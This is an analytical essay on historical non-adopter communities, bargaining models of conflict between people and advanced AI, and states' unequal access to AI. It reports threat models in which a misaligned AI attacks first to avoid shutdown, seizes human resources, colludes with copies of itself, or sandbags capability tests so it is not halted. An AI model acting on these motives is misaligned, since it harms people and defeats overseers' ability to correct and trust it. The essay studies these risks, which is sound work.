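A fair test would also include groups that fought or adopted new technology, since many of them disappeared too. Nobody has a complete list of those groups or of the groups that refused, so we can't estimate from these cases what share of non-adopters survive. The cases can only suggest what the survivors had in common.

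### What the survivors had in common

| | What they refused | What the stronger society wanted | What protected them | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish in the US | Cars, television, military service | Taxes, schooling, vaccination | Law and public sympathy | Still in place, with limits |
| Mennonites in Russia | Military service | Farmers, then soldiers | The tsar's charter | 1800 to 1874 |
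| Hutterites in the US | Military service, private property | Soldiers | Informal tolerance | Until 1917 |
| Moriori | Killing | Land | Distance | Until 1835 |
| Sentinelese | Contact | Very little | The sea and Indian law | Still in place |
| Southeast Asian hill peoples | Rule by lowland states | Workers and soldiers | Mountains | Until about 1950 |
| Tokugawa Japan | Few weapons outright | Little before the 1800s | Distance and its own army | Until the 1850s |

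In most of these cases, the group was safe as long as the stronger society wanted little from it or could trade for what it wanted. This can change without the group doing anything, such as when a war creates a need for soldiers, a new shipping route makes an island valuable, or a road brings loggers.

Distance and terrain protected people well until new transport arrived. After that, a group needed protection from a stronger party that had its own reasons to keep others out. The Sentinelese have such a protector, and the Amish have courts and many sympathetic voters. The Moriori had no protector until it was too late, and even then the land court mostly sided with the invaders.

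Most Amish and Hutterite children also stay in their communities as adults, and both groups remain useful to their neighbours. They trade with outsiders, pay many taxes and refuse only some of the technology others use, which gives outsiders less reason to resent them. Isolated peoples have none of these ties, so they depend more on governments and on neighbouring Indigenous communities that watch for intruders.

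Being able to leave helped the Mennonites and Hutterites more than any promise did. The Amish still use this option. Moore (2026) reports in *Amish threaten mass exodus from New York over vaccine fight* that some in New York have threatened to leave the state over vaccination. But leaving works only if another place will take the group in. Canada accepted the Hutterites in 1918 but banned further Hutterite and Mennonite immigration from 1919 to 1922.

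## How people would fare against far more capable AI

War between people and AI is most likely while either side could plausibly win. Once AI is far more capable, people would have little chance of winning a fight and would pose little threat to the AI. How they fare then depends on whether the AI still needs something from them and, if it doesn't, on how much it cares about them.

Nobody can test these claims yet, so the evidence consists of models and analogies. The models assume an AI that acts as if it pursues goals. An AI is aligned to the extent that its goals match what people want. A misaligned AI could come into conflict with people without any hostility, because its goals may require the same land, energy or materials.

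### Whether the two sides would fight

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to misaligned AI with roughly human-level power. He argues that two familiar causes of war, commitment problems and disagreement about who would win, would be unusually severe between people and AI.

AI capabilities are hard to measure. A score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely an AI is to win a war, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training. There are no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from, and biological weapons might be useless against software. Some people may be overconfident because they cannot imagine AI as anything but an obedient tool.

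Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. People think they have a 70% chance of winning, so they expect fighting to get them 56% of the total on average. The AI puts its own chance at 60%, so it expects 48%. These shares add up to 104%, so no division can satisfy both sides. If people also put their chance at 60%, the shares would add up to 96% and a deal would be possible.

The commitment problem arises because AI keeps improving. Developers use more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems can help to build their successors. People would be losing relative power, so they might attack an AI now because they could not trust it to keep to today's terms once it was stronger. The AI might expect this and strike first. Some compromises would also shift power, such as an AI accepting an off-switch, which would weaken it, or people letting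 it improve itself, which would make it a stronger opponent in later disputes.

Goldstein adds that such a war might be hard to limit. Enemies often limit wars by respecting obvious boundaries that protect both sides, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no civilians for people to spare in return, and its data centres may be in human cities.

His proposals include better measurement, a cap on how fast capabilities grow, and giving AI a territory such as Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect. The cap has the clearest support from the bargaining models, where a slower shift in power can prevent a war. But in the earlier example, the slower shift left the declining side no better off than fighting would have.

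Goldstein's argument excludes AI that is dramatically stronger than people, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap grows. He compares that case to people stepping on ant-hills, which involves no strategy. His argument therefore covers the period before a very large gap opens, and it does not show that people would be safe afterwards.

### Legal rights that make peace worth more

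Goldstein has also worked with the legal scholar Peter Salib on a way to prevent such a war. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company will want to switch off or retrain a system that pursues other goals. A capable AI would expect this, which gives it a reason to disable people first. They illustrate the problem with these payoffs:

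| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People do not attack | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would do little more to deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down. A promise not to shut it down would be hard to believe, since people might change their minds as AI improved.

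Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People might then trade computing power for a cure for a disease. No contract could prevent a war of extermination, because nobody would be left to enforce it. But a long series of small trades could make peace worth more than a victory that ended the trading.

With the payoffs above, attacking a peaceful opponent brings an extra 2,000. Suppose trade would bring each side 250 a year, and each values next year's gains at 0.9 of this year's. Trade would then be worth 2,500 in total to each side, so neither would attack if it expected the other to remain peaceful. If trade were worth only 150 a year to the AI, the total would be 1,500 and the AI would attack. Even at 250 a year, a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, so trade alone does not guarantee peace.

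Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AI. They accept that a system that could reliably overpower humanity may need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. But they expect people to remain useful to AI for a long time after it surpasses them.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett (2024) also supports legal freedoms for AI, because a system that can pursue its goals openly has less reason to deceive people or escape. He is more optimistic about the extreme case too. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) reports Barnett's reply that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them.

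That seems right for an AI that can get everything it wants elsewhere, but it is less comforting if the AI wants the resources people live on. After 1815 the United States needed little from Native nations except land, and those nations became less secure as a result.

### What ants could sell us

Katja Grace (2023) disputes the argument, sometimes made by people who expect the worst from powerful AI, that it won't trade with us because "we don't trade with ants". In a post for the research group AI Impacts, she argues that ants could do many things worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, guarding crops against other insects or repairing cracks that people cannot reach. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 of food a day.

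We can't force ants to provide most of these services. Grace thinks we don't trade for them because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would give in return, and ants may be unable to keep an agreement. An AI would not have this problem with people.

This is a good answer to the claim that a large gap always rules out trade. Its weakness, as Grace herself points out, is that AI may eventually do everything that people can, whereas ants can do many things that people can't. She thinks people might still have some niche uses for a while, because AI could become very powerful before it can do every human job.

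Communication also makes threats possible. One of Grace's examples of a useful bargain is telling ants to leave the house or be killed. The ants would gain, since they would die without a deal, but they would lose their home, which makes their terms worse than those Athens offered Melos.

### Comparative advantage and the option of taking

Economists use comparative advantage to explain why a less productive worker can still find work. Suppose an AI can produce either 100 units of research or 100 meals in an hour, while a person can produce either 1 unit of research or 10 meals. The AI is better at both, but if the person cooks ten meals, the AI saves six minutes, in which it can produce 10 units of research. The AI could trade up to 10 units for the meals without losing anything, and the person gains by receiving more than the 1 unit they could have produced in that hour. The person has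 a comparative advantage in cooking because they give up only 0.1 units of research per meal, while the AI gives up 1.

The argument compares trading with leaving each other alone, so it assumes that neither side can simply take what it wants. Suppose the land that feeds the cook could instead power the AI for another twelve minutes of every hour. That would produce 20 units of research, twice what the AI saves by having someone else cook, so the AI would seize the land if it could do so easily.

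An AI that respected property rights could still offer more for the land than the cook could earn by using it. This would help landowners but hurt people who rent land or buy the food grown on it. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks comparative advantage could preserve well-paid jobs, but he makes an exception for this case. Mohseni notes that Smith accepts it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI if energy can be turned into computing power.

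The argument also depends on AI time being scarce. If an hour of AI time costs $1, the cook saves the AI's owner ten cents, so nobody would pay more than that for the ten meals. Mohseni cites work by Pascual Restrepo and other economists in which, once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human labour. We can use comparative advantage to work out which job a person should do, but not whether the pay will cover food and rent.

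### Four restraints on an AI that can steal

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks when a superintelligence that could steal from people would choose not to. He assumes it gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people have, such as zinc. He begins with a world where people can punish it, then removes their protections one at a time.

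In the first model, people can fine the AI or limit its electricity. The threat deters theft only if they would carry it out. If they would lose 50 from a theft and 20 from punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it. If they would lose 60 from punishing the theft, they will put up with it, so the AI steals the zinc even though the punishment would have hurt it.

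Next, Thompson considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI limits what it takes so that they stay. The Mennonites in Russia had similar leverage, but only because they had somewhere to go. But several AI systems might collude, and Mohseni adds that copies of one model might bargain as a single party.

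The third AI has no rivals, so people have nowhere to flee. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler who expects to keep taking from the same people has an interest in keeping them productive. Suppose seizing everything would bring the AI 100 once but only 5 in each later period, because people would have little reason or ability to produce, while taxing them would bring it 30 in every period.

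The AI therefore gets 70 more now by seizing everything than by taxing, but 25 less in each later period. Its choice depends on its discount factor, the value it places now on one unit in the next period. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 in total and seizing is worth 145. At 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and seizing is worth 105. The AI taxes people if its discount factor is at least 70/95, or about 0.74.

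Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He warns that developers who try to make AI safer by giving it short-term goals could make it more likely to seize everything. But even without a natural lifespan, an AI that expects a newer model to replace it has little reason to be patient. An AI that could make seized resources grow by more than about 36% per period would also do better by seizing everything now and investing it, however long it expected to exist.

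An AI that taxed people would dominate them without war, and it might not leave them much. It would need to leave them only enough to keep them producing. Thompson says the same model covers slavery. A patient owner would provide healthcare and education if these raised output enough.

In the last model, the AI has only one chance to take from people and no stake in what they produce later. People respond by making only enough for themselves, so there is little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay before they produce it. Thompson took this idea from Peter Leeson's research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

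Suppose the AI can pay people in advance for zinc that would be worth 40 to it on delivery, or ignore them, which would be worth 30 now. It pays in advance if its discount factor over the waiting time is at least 0.75. Otherwise it ignores them, and they live at subsistence.

This seems the weakest of the four protections, because the AI in the model cannot force people to work. Many conquerors have forced conquered people to work. Withholding future production also doesn't protect what already exists, including the land and any zinc still in the ground.

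Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, requires three conditions: people have no credible sanctions, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is impatient. People could still fare badly without full confiscation, for example if they had to give up 90% of their output in tribute.

### Whether people would be better off than before AI

Mohseni uses a higher standard, asking when a peaceful arrangement would leave people better off than they were before AI (the no-interaction baseline). Mohseni examines the hope that, because people and AI need each other, they will form a mutualism, biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners.

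In Mohseni's model, the two sides divide one unit of resources. A share x is worth 1 − e^(−sx) to people, where s is how productive resources are in their hands. Before AI, people had the whole unit and s was 1, so their position was worth about 0.632. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for them, s is 10 and they need a share of only 0.1 to be as well off as before. Mohseni calls this share x_h.

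The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its potential output that it could produce without human help. Suppose θ is 0.7 and the AI does not care about people. Human cooperation provides the other 30% of its output, so the AI would give up at most 30% of the resources to get it. People need only 10%, so a deal can benefit both. Once θ reaches 0.9, no such deal exists.

In Mohseni's model, the AI's capability, κ, is how much it can achieve for its own goals with one unit of resources. Capability doesn't affect this result, because doubling κ doubles the AI's output both with and without people. It matters to people who have no aligned AI mainly because Mohseni expects a more capable AI to be more independent, bargain harder and be harder to hurt.

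Even a fully dependent AI may not give people a good deal. Suppose people need 5% of the resources to keep working, and conflict would halve the value of their pre-AI position. An AI that can dictate terms would give them only the 5%, which is worth about 0.39 to them. That is better than the 0.32 they would have if bargaining failed, but well below the 0.632 they had before. They are in the same position as the fishing village that pays the town to keep its bay open.

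People's other source of leverage is the damage they can do to the AI. If it no longer needs them, they can keep a tenth of the resources only by threatening to destroy more than a tenth of its potential output. The damage they can do may not grow as fast as that output. A loss of 20 units is a fifth of the output of an AI that can produce 100, but only a fiftieth for one that can produce 1,000. Mohseni doesn't call a deal mutualism if it rests only on such threats, because the AI would be better off if people did not exist.

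### How much the AI would have to care

Without leverage, people must rely on the AI's alignment. Mohseni's α is the weight the AI gives to human welfare, and 1 − α is the weight it gives to its own goals. If an AI that doesn't need people leaves them the share they need, it gives up κ × x_h of its own output, and they get a share worth 0.632 to them. It will leave them that share only if α × 0.632 is at least (1 − α) × κ × x_h, so α must be at least κx_h/(κx_h + 0.632).

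With x_h at 0.1, the requirement rises quickly with capability. The last column gives the exact amount needed when the AI has all the bargaining power:

| AI capability (κ) | Minimum α under any bargain | α needed if the AI dictates terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The individual numbers mean little, because they depend on the units used to compare human welfare with the AI's goals. Mohseni claims that the requirement approaches perfect alignment as capability grows, whichever units we choose.

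This depends on an assumption that Mohseni calls insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources must grow without limit relative to the value people place on that unit. More resources would help with almost any open-ended goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible. The assumption fits less well for an AI whose goal is to finish a particular task, and Mohseni accepts that it could be false.

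Mohseni tested how much the assumption matters by solving the model for more than 16,000 combinations of conditions. About 42% of the combinations required near-perfect alignment (an α of at least 0.9) when the value of the AI's goals grew with its capability, and none did when it stayed independent of capability. He warns that these percentages reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities, but they do show that the need for near-perfect alignment comes from this assumption.

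Some alignment may still be necessary. Barnett's reply works best if people care only about what they consume, because an AI with limited goals can satisfy them while giving up little. But people may also want the power to correct an AI. Suppose this power makes up half of their welfare, and using it would change the AI's goals half the time. An AI about to fully achieve its goals would accept correction only if α, the weight it gives human welfare, were at least 0.5. If correction always worked, α would have to be at least 0.67. A misaligned AI would therefore be less willing to accept more effective oversight.

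### Stopping in time

People could try to stop AI development while they still have leverage. In Mohseni's model, they do this when they expect the next stage to leave them worse off than the present. Stopping can be wasteful, because a more capable AI might produce enough to make both sides better off. But the AI would need to promise that people would still get a good share of the gains once it no longer needed them, and they may have no reason to believe that promise.

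A moderately aligned AI can make this problem worse. In one example, Mohseni varied how independent the later AI would be and how much bargaining power it would have. People stopped development wastefully in 65% of these cases when α, which measures how much the AI cares about people, was 0, and in 86% when it was 0.8. The more caring AI gave people a better deal at first, so they had more to lose by continuing. The waste disappeared only when α was almost 1.

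Stopping at the right time also requires people to know how capable the AI is. If they would halt any AI they knew was highly capable, such an AI has a reason to deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging). Suppose continued operation is worth 100 to the AI and testers catch sandbagging 30% of the time. Sandbagging then gains the AI 70 on average, so it will hide its abilities if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 70.

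This applies to an aligned AI too if it values continuing. In the model, sandbagging is therefore not evidence of misalignment, and people cannot rely on test results to decide when to stop. This is a problem for Goldstein's proposal to prevent war through better measurement. Mohseni recommends against basing decisions to halt AI on capability alone. He also suggests securing commitments while people can still refuse to continue, since the AI will have more bargaining power later.

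### Which people would have leverage

An AI might depend on human work without depending on any particular group of people. If several similar groups can supply what it needs, each has to undercut the others. Mohseni shows that the price then falls until every group gets only what it would have without a deal. The United States similarly made Native nations compete to sell land.

Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls such an input. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92% independent, even if the AI doesn't care about the group. The rest of the population needs an α of 0.81 to stay better off when the AI is only 50% independent.

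These figures also depend on the assumption that the other 95% have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. When Mohseni gave the 95% the same advantages as the small group, they needed no alignment at the 50% mark. Still, the example shows why controlling chips might preserve human leverage without protecting most people, who would have to rely on the goodwill of those in control.

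Competition between AI systems creates a similar problem for alignment. An AI that leaves resources to people has fewer left for its own growth than one that keeps everything. Suppose aligned systems leave people 10% of their resources, and monitors take half the resources of any misaligned system they catch. The monitors must then catch at least a fifth of the misaligned systems to stop them from gradually taking over.

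### Mohseni's replies to objections

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted a long time. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside our cells, descend from separate organisms and have survived inside much larger hosts. Mohseni argues that the weaker partner lasts in such cases because the stronger one still needs it or controls its reproduction. One single-celled organism lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to perform one of their essential functions. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

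A domesticated species can do well by some measures, so we cannot rule out that people would live comfortably under AI control. But they would no longer make the important decisions about their own lives, so this would not be the partnership that optimists hope for.

Another objection is that AI could make the economy so large that keeping people comfortable would take almost none of it. Mohseni agrees that growth makes people easier to support. If resources became more productive for people as quickly as AI became more capable, the required α would stop rising. If both started at 1 and grew equally, it would stay at about 0.73 even if the AI dictated terms. But an AI that gave no weight to human welfare would still have no reason to give up even a small share of resources, and technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far.

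Mohseni accepts Barnett's point that an AI with no use for people might leave them alone. If the AI could get everything it wanted without affecting what people have, they would keep the position they had before AI. But they could also lose that position without a war, because the AI could outbid them for land and energy.

Laws might protect people after they lose their economic leverage. Mohseni replies that someone must still enforce those laws against the AI. If another AI enforces them, people depend on that system's goals. If a restriction inside the AI enforces them, he considers that a form of alignment. Where AI remains a tool, the people who control it take its place in the model, and the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else.

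This reply is strongest when one AI, or a group acting together, could ignore every other power. If several strong parties each benefited from a legal system, they might enforce rules that also protected weaker people. American courts protect the Amish this way. But the Cherokee won their Supreme Court case and still lost their land, so legal protection is much less reliable when the stronger side badly wants something.

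### Whether human output stays worth having

Thompson is more optimistic than Mohseni largely because he assumes that human output remains valuable to AI. He argues from comparative advantage that a superintelligence would have better uses for its time than making zinc. Mohseni assumes that AI will eventually need no human help, though he grants that new tasks for people might keep appearing.

In Thompson's tax example, seizing everything brings the AI only 5 in each later period because nobody else makes much zinc. If the AI could put its own machines on the land and produce 35, seizing everything would bring 100 at once and 35 in each later period, compared with 30 per period from taxing. Seizing would then be better for the AI at any discount factor, so patience would no longer protect people.

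Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, which he thinks would have little reason to steal but might harm people through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. But people may have nothing to pay a self-sufficient AI with. It would also have a reason to steal if it wanted more land or energy.

The two models are easier to reconcile while AI still depends on people. In Thompson's model, AI would tax people and keep them productive, while in Mohseni's it would pay them at least enough to keep working, though possibly less than they had before AI. Mohseni recommends measuring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires people. If that amount fell towards zero, Thompson's reasons for optimism would weaken even if AI became no more capable.

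## States with unequal access to advanced AI

At the end of 2026, states differ less in the quality of the AI they can obtain than in how much of it they can run and who can cut off their access. A country with no AI companies can download a model only a few months behind the best ones on sale. These gaps have been measured, but the idea that one state's lead could become decisive is a forecast, as are most claims about whether its rivals would attack to prevent that.

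### The gap in 2026

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas companies offer closed models only through their own services. The lag between open-weight and closed models shows roughly how far behind a state would be if the leading companies refused to serve it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months for the first five months of 2026. Epoch AI's estimate in October 2025 was about three months.

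The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where AI is most directly useful as a weapon. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that two recent Chinese models performed about as well in the institute's own tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

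Some of these figures probably make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Open models were four to six months behind on public questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

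The difference in ability behind a lag of several months also depends on how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI compares the average gap in early 2026 to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress became twice as fast, the same four-month lag would mean about twice the difference in ability.

Still, a model some months behind the leading ones can do a lot of damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A state that could never win a war against the United States can therefore get a cheap way to harm it.

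Computing power is much less evenly spread. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. GPUs are the chips that train and run AI. These shares include only clusters that researchers knew about, and they count chips by location, so China's share leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But the gap is so wide that better data would probably not change the ranking. Two states with the same model could still differ greatly in how much they can do with it. If one can run 50,000 copies and the other 1,000, the first can search 50 times as much software for weaknesses each day.

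Microsoft estimated that about a quarter of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 14% in poorer ones. The United States ranked only about 24th by this measure, far behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain such a lead through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative, and most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much.

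Davidson's argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do the mental and physical work people do. A country with AGI could spend its output on more AI workers, which would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Growth would get faster as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation, the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster.

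Suppose a leader produces 60 units a year and everyone else produces 40, with no trade or copying between them. If k is 0.001, the leader starts by growing at 6% a year and the others at 4%:

| Years | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If both sides had grown at the same steady rate, the leader's share would have stayed at 60%. The equation gives infinite output soon after the last row, so it can only describe the years before growth runs into physical limits.

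Trade makes the leader's task harder. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

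No country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips, for example, requires Dutch machines. But a leading country with more than half of world output could survive a halt in trade that hurt everyone equally, and it might recover within a few years, or even weeks, if growth were fast enough. It could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

Davidson finds it a more convincing objection that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can buy products and take them apart, hire away staff or steal designs. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If an American AI taught German workers to build better robots in German factories, many of the new robots would be in Germany. German firms might even keep most of the profit if several AI companies competed for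 their business, but a sole supplier could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain.

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks an American-led bloc would most likely do this, by tightening its controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The bloc's smaller members would have reason to worry, because if 51 equal partners can leave 49 others behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Tlaxcala took a similar risk when it helped Cortés against the Mexica. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together.

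*Sharper* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how Chinese developers have tried to make up for a shortage of chips. One method is distillation, in which they train their own models on the answers of American ones. Chinese models are only a short time behind American ones, which suggests that distillation and the developers' own research have been effective so far.

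A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that leaks would become rare once AI systems did the research, since no human employees would know the secrets. This would hinder spies more than customers, who can learn from whatever the leader sells. The commenter also assumes that the rest of the world would not attack the leader or cut off its trade.

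### When a lead feeds itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report by the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) for the research organisation RAND, models when copying is strong enough to close a gap between a leader and a follower. The two differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and their computing hardware. The follower tends to catch up in each of these. But wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use.

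Suppose the leads in quality and use are both 1 on the model's scale, and each would fade by 0.2 a year if nothing sustained it. If each lead adds 0.9 a year to the other, both grow by 0.7 a year. In a less favourable case, each lead fades by 0.25 a year, while use adds only 0.05 to quality and quality adds 0.1 to use, so both leads shrink. When hardware is plentiful and better AI does not directly speed up its own improvement, the gap widens if the product of the two feedbacks (0.81 in the first case) exceeds the product of the two rates of fading (0.04).

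Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The gap tended to close in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income per person reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares depend on the assumptions sampled and are not probabilities. In 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap, a lead in AI quality directly increased its own growth, as it might if AI systems designed their successors. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so more than 60% of all runs assumed this effect from the start.

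A country can have a hundred times another's income per person without dominating it. The United States produces more than 100 times as much per person as Burundi, yet Burundi is independent, partly because it has little that the United States wants. A rival great power that fell equally far behind might be in more danger.

### From economic lead to military control

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead routed a large Iraqi army in a few days of ground fighting. If superintelligence compressed decades of progress into a few years, a lead of a year or two could have the same effect.

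The example is good evidence about battles between armies but weaker evidence about control, since American forces in Iraq struggled against insurgents after 2003 despite an even larger technological lead.

*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that AGI would be less revolutionary in war than many people suppose. One reason is that opponents learn to be unpredictable. If a commander tosses a coin to decide which of two roads a convoy will take, even a perfect reasoner can guess right only half the time. Unpredictability limits what better decisions can achieve, but it is little help against better weapons, because an opponent with enough drones could watch both roads.

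Nuclear weapons are a stronger obstacle, because they give a state great leverage even if it has no chance of winning a war. To remove that leverage, the leading state would have to find and destroy almost all of its rival's weapons or shoot them down. If the rival had 200 warheads and the leading state stopped 95% of them, ten would still get through. The leading state also could not fully test its attack and defences before relying on them.

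Specialists disagree about whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of destruction. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that Perry World House commissioned with RAND, covers this debate. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so nuclear deterrence does little to protect other countries unless a nuclear-armed ally has promised to defend them.

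The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is a useful comparison. The Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe during those years despite having no atomic bombs. The American stockpile was small at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. The bomb took years to become a usable advantage, and by then the Soviet Union had copied it.

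In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes applies similar caution to the United States and China. He describes several ways either country could gain or lose power as AGI approaches and after it arrives, and he stresses the limits on turning AGI into power. A government would still have to build factories, re-equip its forces and persuade its institutions to change, so the country that invents AGI could gain less than one that adopts it faster.

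### Attacking before the lead arrives

If a government expects a rival's AI to become decisive, it may prefer to attack while it still can. The same commitment problem makes declining states fight in bargaining models of war. AI could make the problem worse, since the change might be fast and hard for outsiders to foresee.

The decision to attack would depend heavily on a government's beliefs. Suppose a government would suffer 100 units of harm if a rival's lead became decisive, and 20 units from launching an attack that was certain to prevent this. It should wait if it thinks the lead has a 10% chance of becoming decisive, but attack if it thinks the chance is 30%. If the attack would work only half the time, the government should attack only if it thinks the chance is above 40%. Two governments with the same intelligence reports could easily reach different conclusions.

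Sytsma's simulations suggest that delay could hurt the weaker side. He tested a package of measures to deny the leader chips and slow its use of AI, starting when the leader was already five times richer. When AI quality was reinforcing its own growth, even the strongest version of the package prevented a hundredfold gap only 12% of the time. It succeeded 93% of the time in the other cases, though there were only about 80 such cases. The model does not include war, but it shows why a follower might feel pressure to act early, when it knows least about whether the danger is real.

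States have attacked rivals' weapons programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But the United States let the Soviet Union build its bomb, and in the early 1960s American leaders considered striking China's nuclear programme and decided against it. The countries attacked were much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons, so a preventive attack on a smaller state's AI programme seems more likely than an attack by the United States or China on the other's.

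Even so, some American analysts take the second possibility seriously. CNAS advises the United States to rehearse for intervention against China, and Stokes has said the options should include spying and military strikes on Chinese data centres. The United States is currently ahead, so it would be attacking to keep its lead.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If any state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data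 centres. The threat is meant to deter any state from trying. The proposal also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen the economy and armed forces.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticises mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for a nuclear attack, which would be easy to detect, while MAIM threatens to attack a research programme before it has hurt anyone. It is also unclear when a project would become dangerous enough to justify sabotage. A state might strike too late, or start a war by striking an ordinary commercial project.

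The threat also has to be believable. Suppose sabotage would work 80% of the time but carry a 20% chance of a war with losses of 200, an expected loss of 40. A state that expected to lose 40 from its rival's success would gain only 32 from sabotage, less than the expected loss from war, so it would not act. A state that expected to lose 100 would gain 80, so it would. MAIM therefore works best if governments believe that superintelligence would be decisive. If they doubt it, the threat is not believable, though there is also less to deter.

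A state that slows its AI programme also needs to trust its rivals to leave it alone and not race ahead. Both promises are hard to check, because a data centre that trains a dangerous model can look much like one that serves ordinary customers.

### Two cut-offs in 2026

Restrictions on access to advanced AI have already occurred, but there is no public record so far of anyone sabotaging a rival's data centre to stop a bid for superintelligence.

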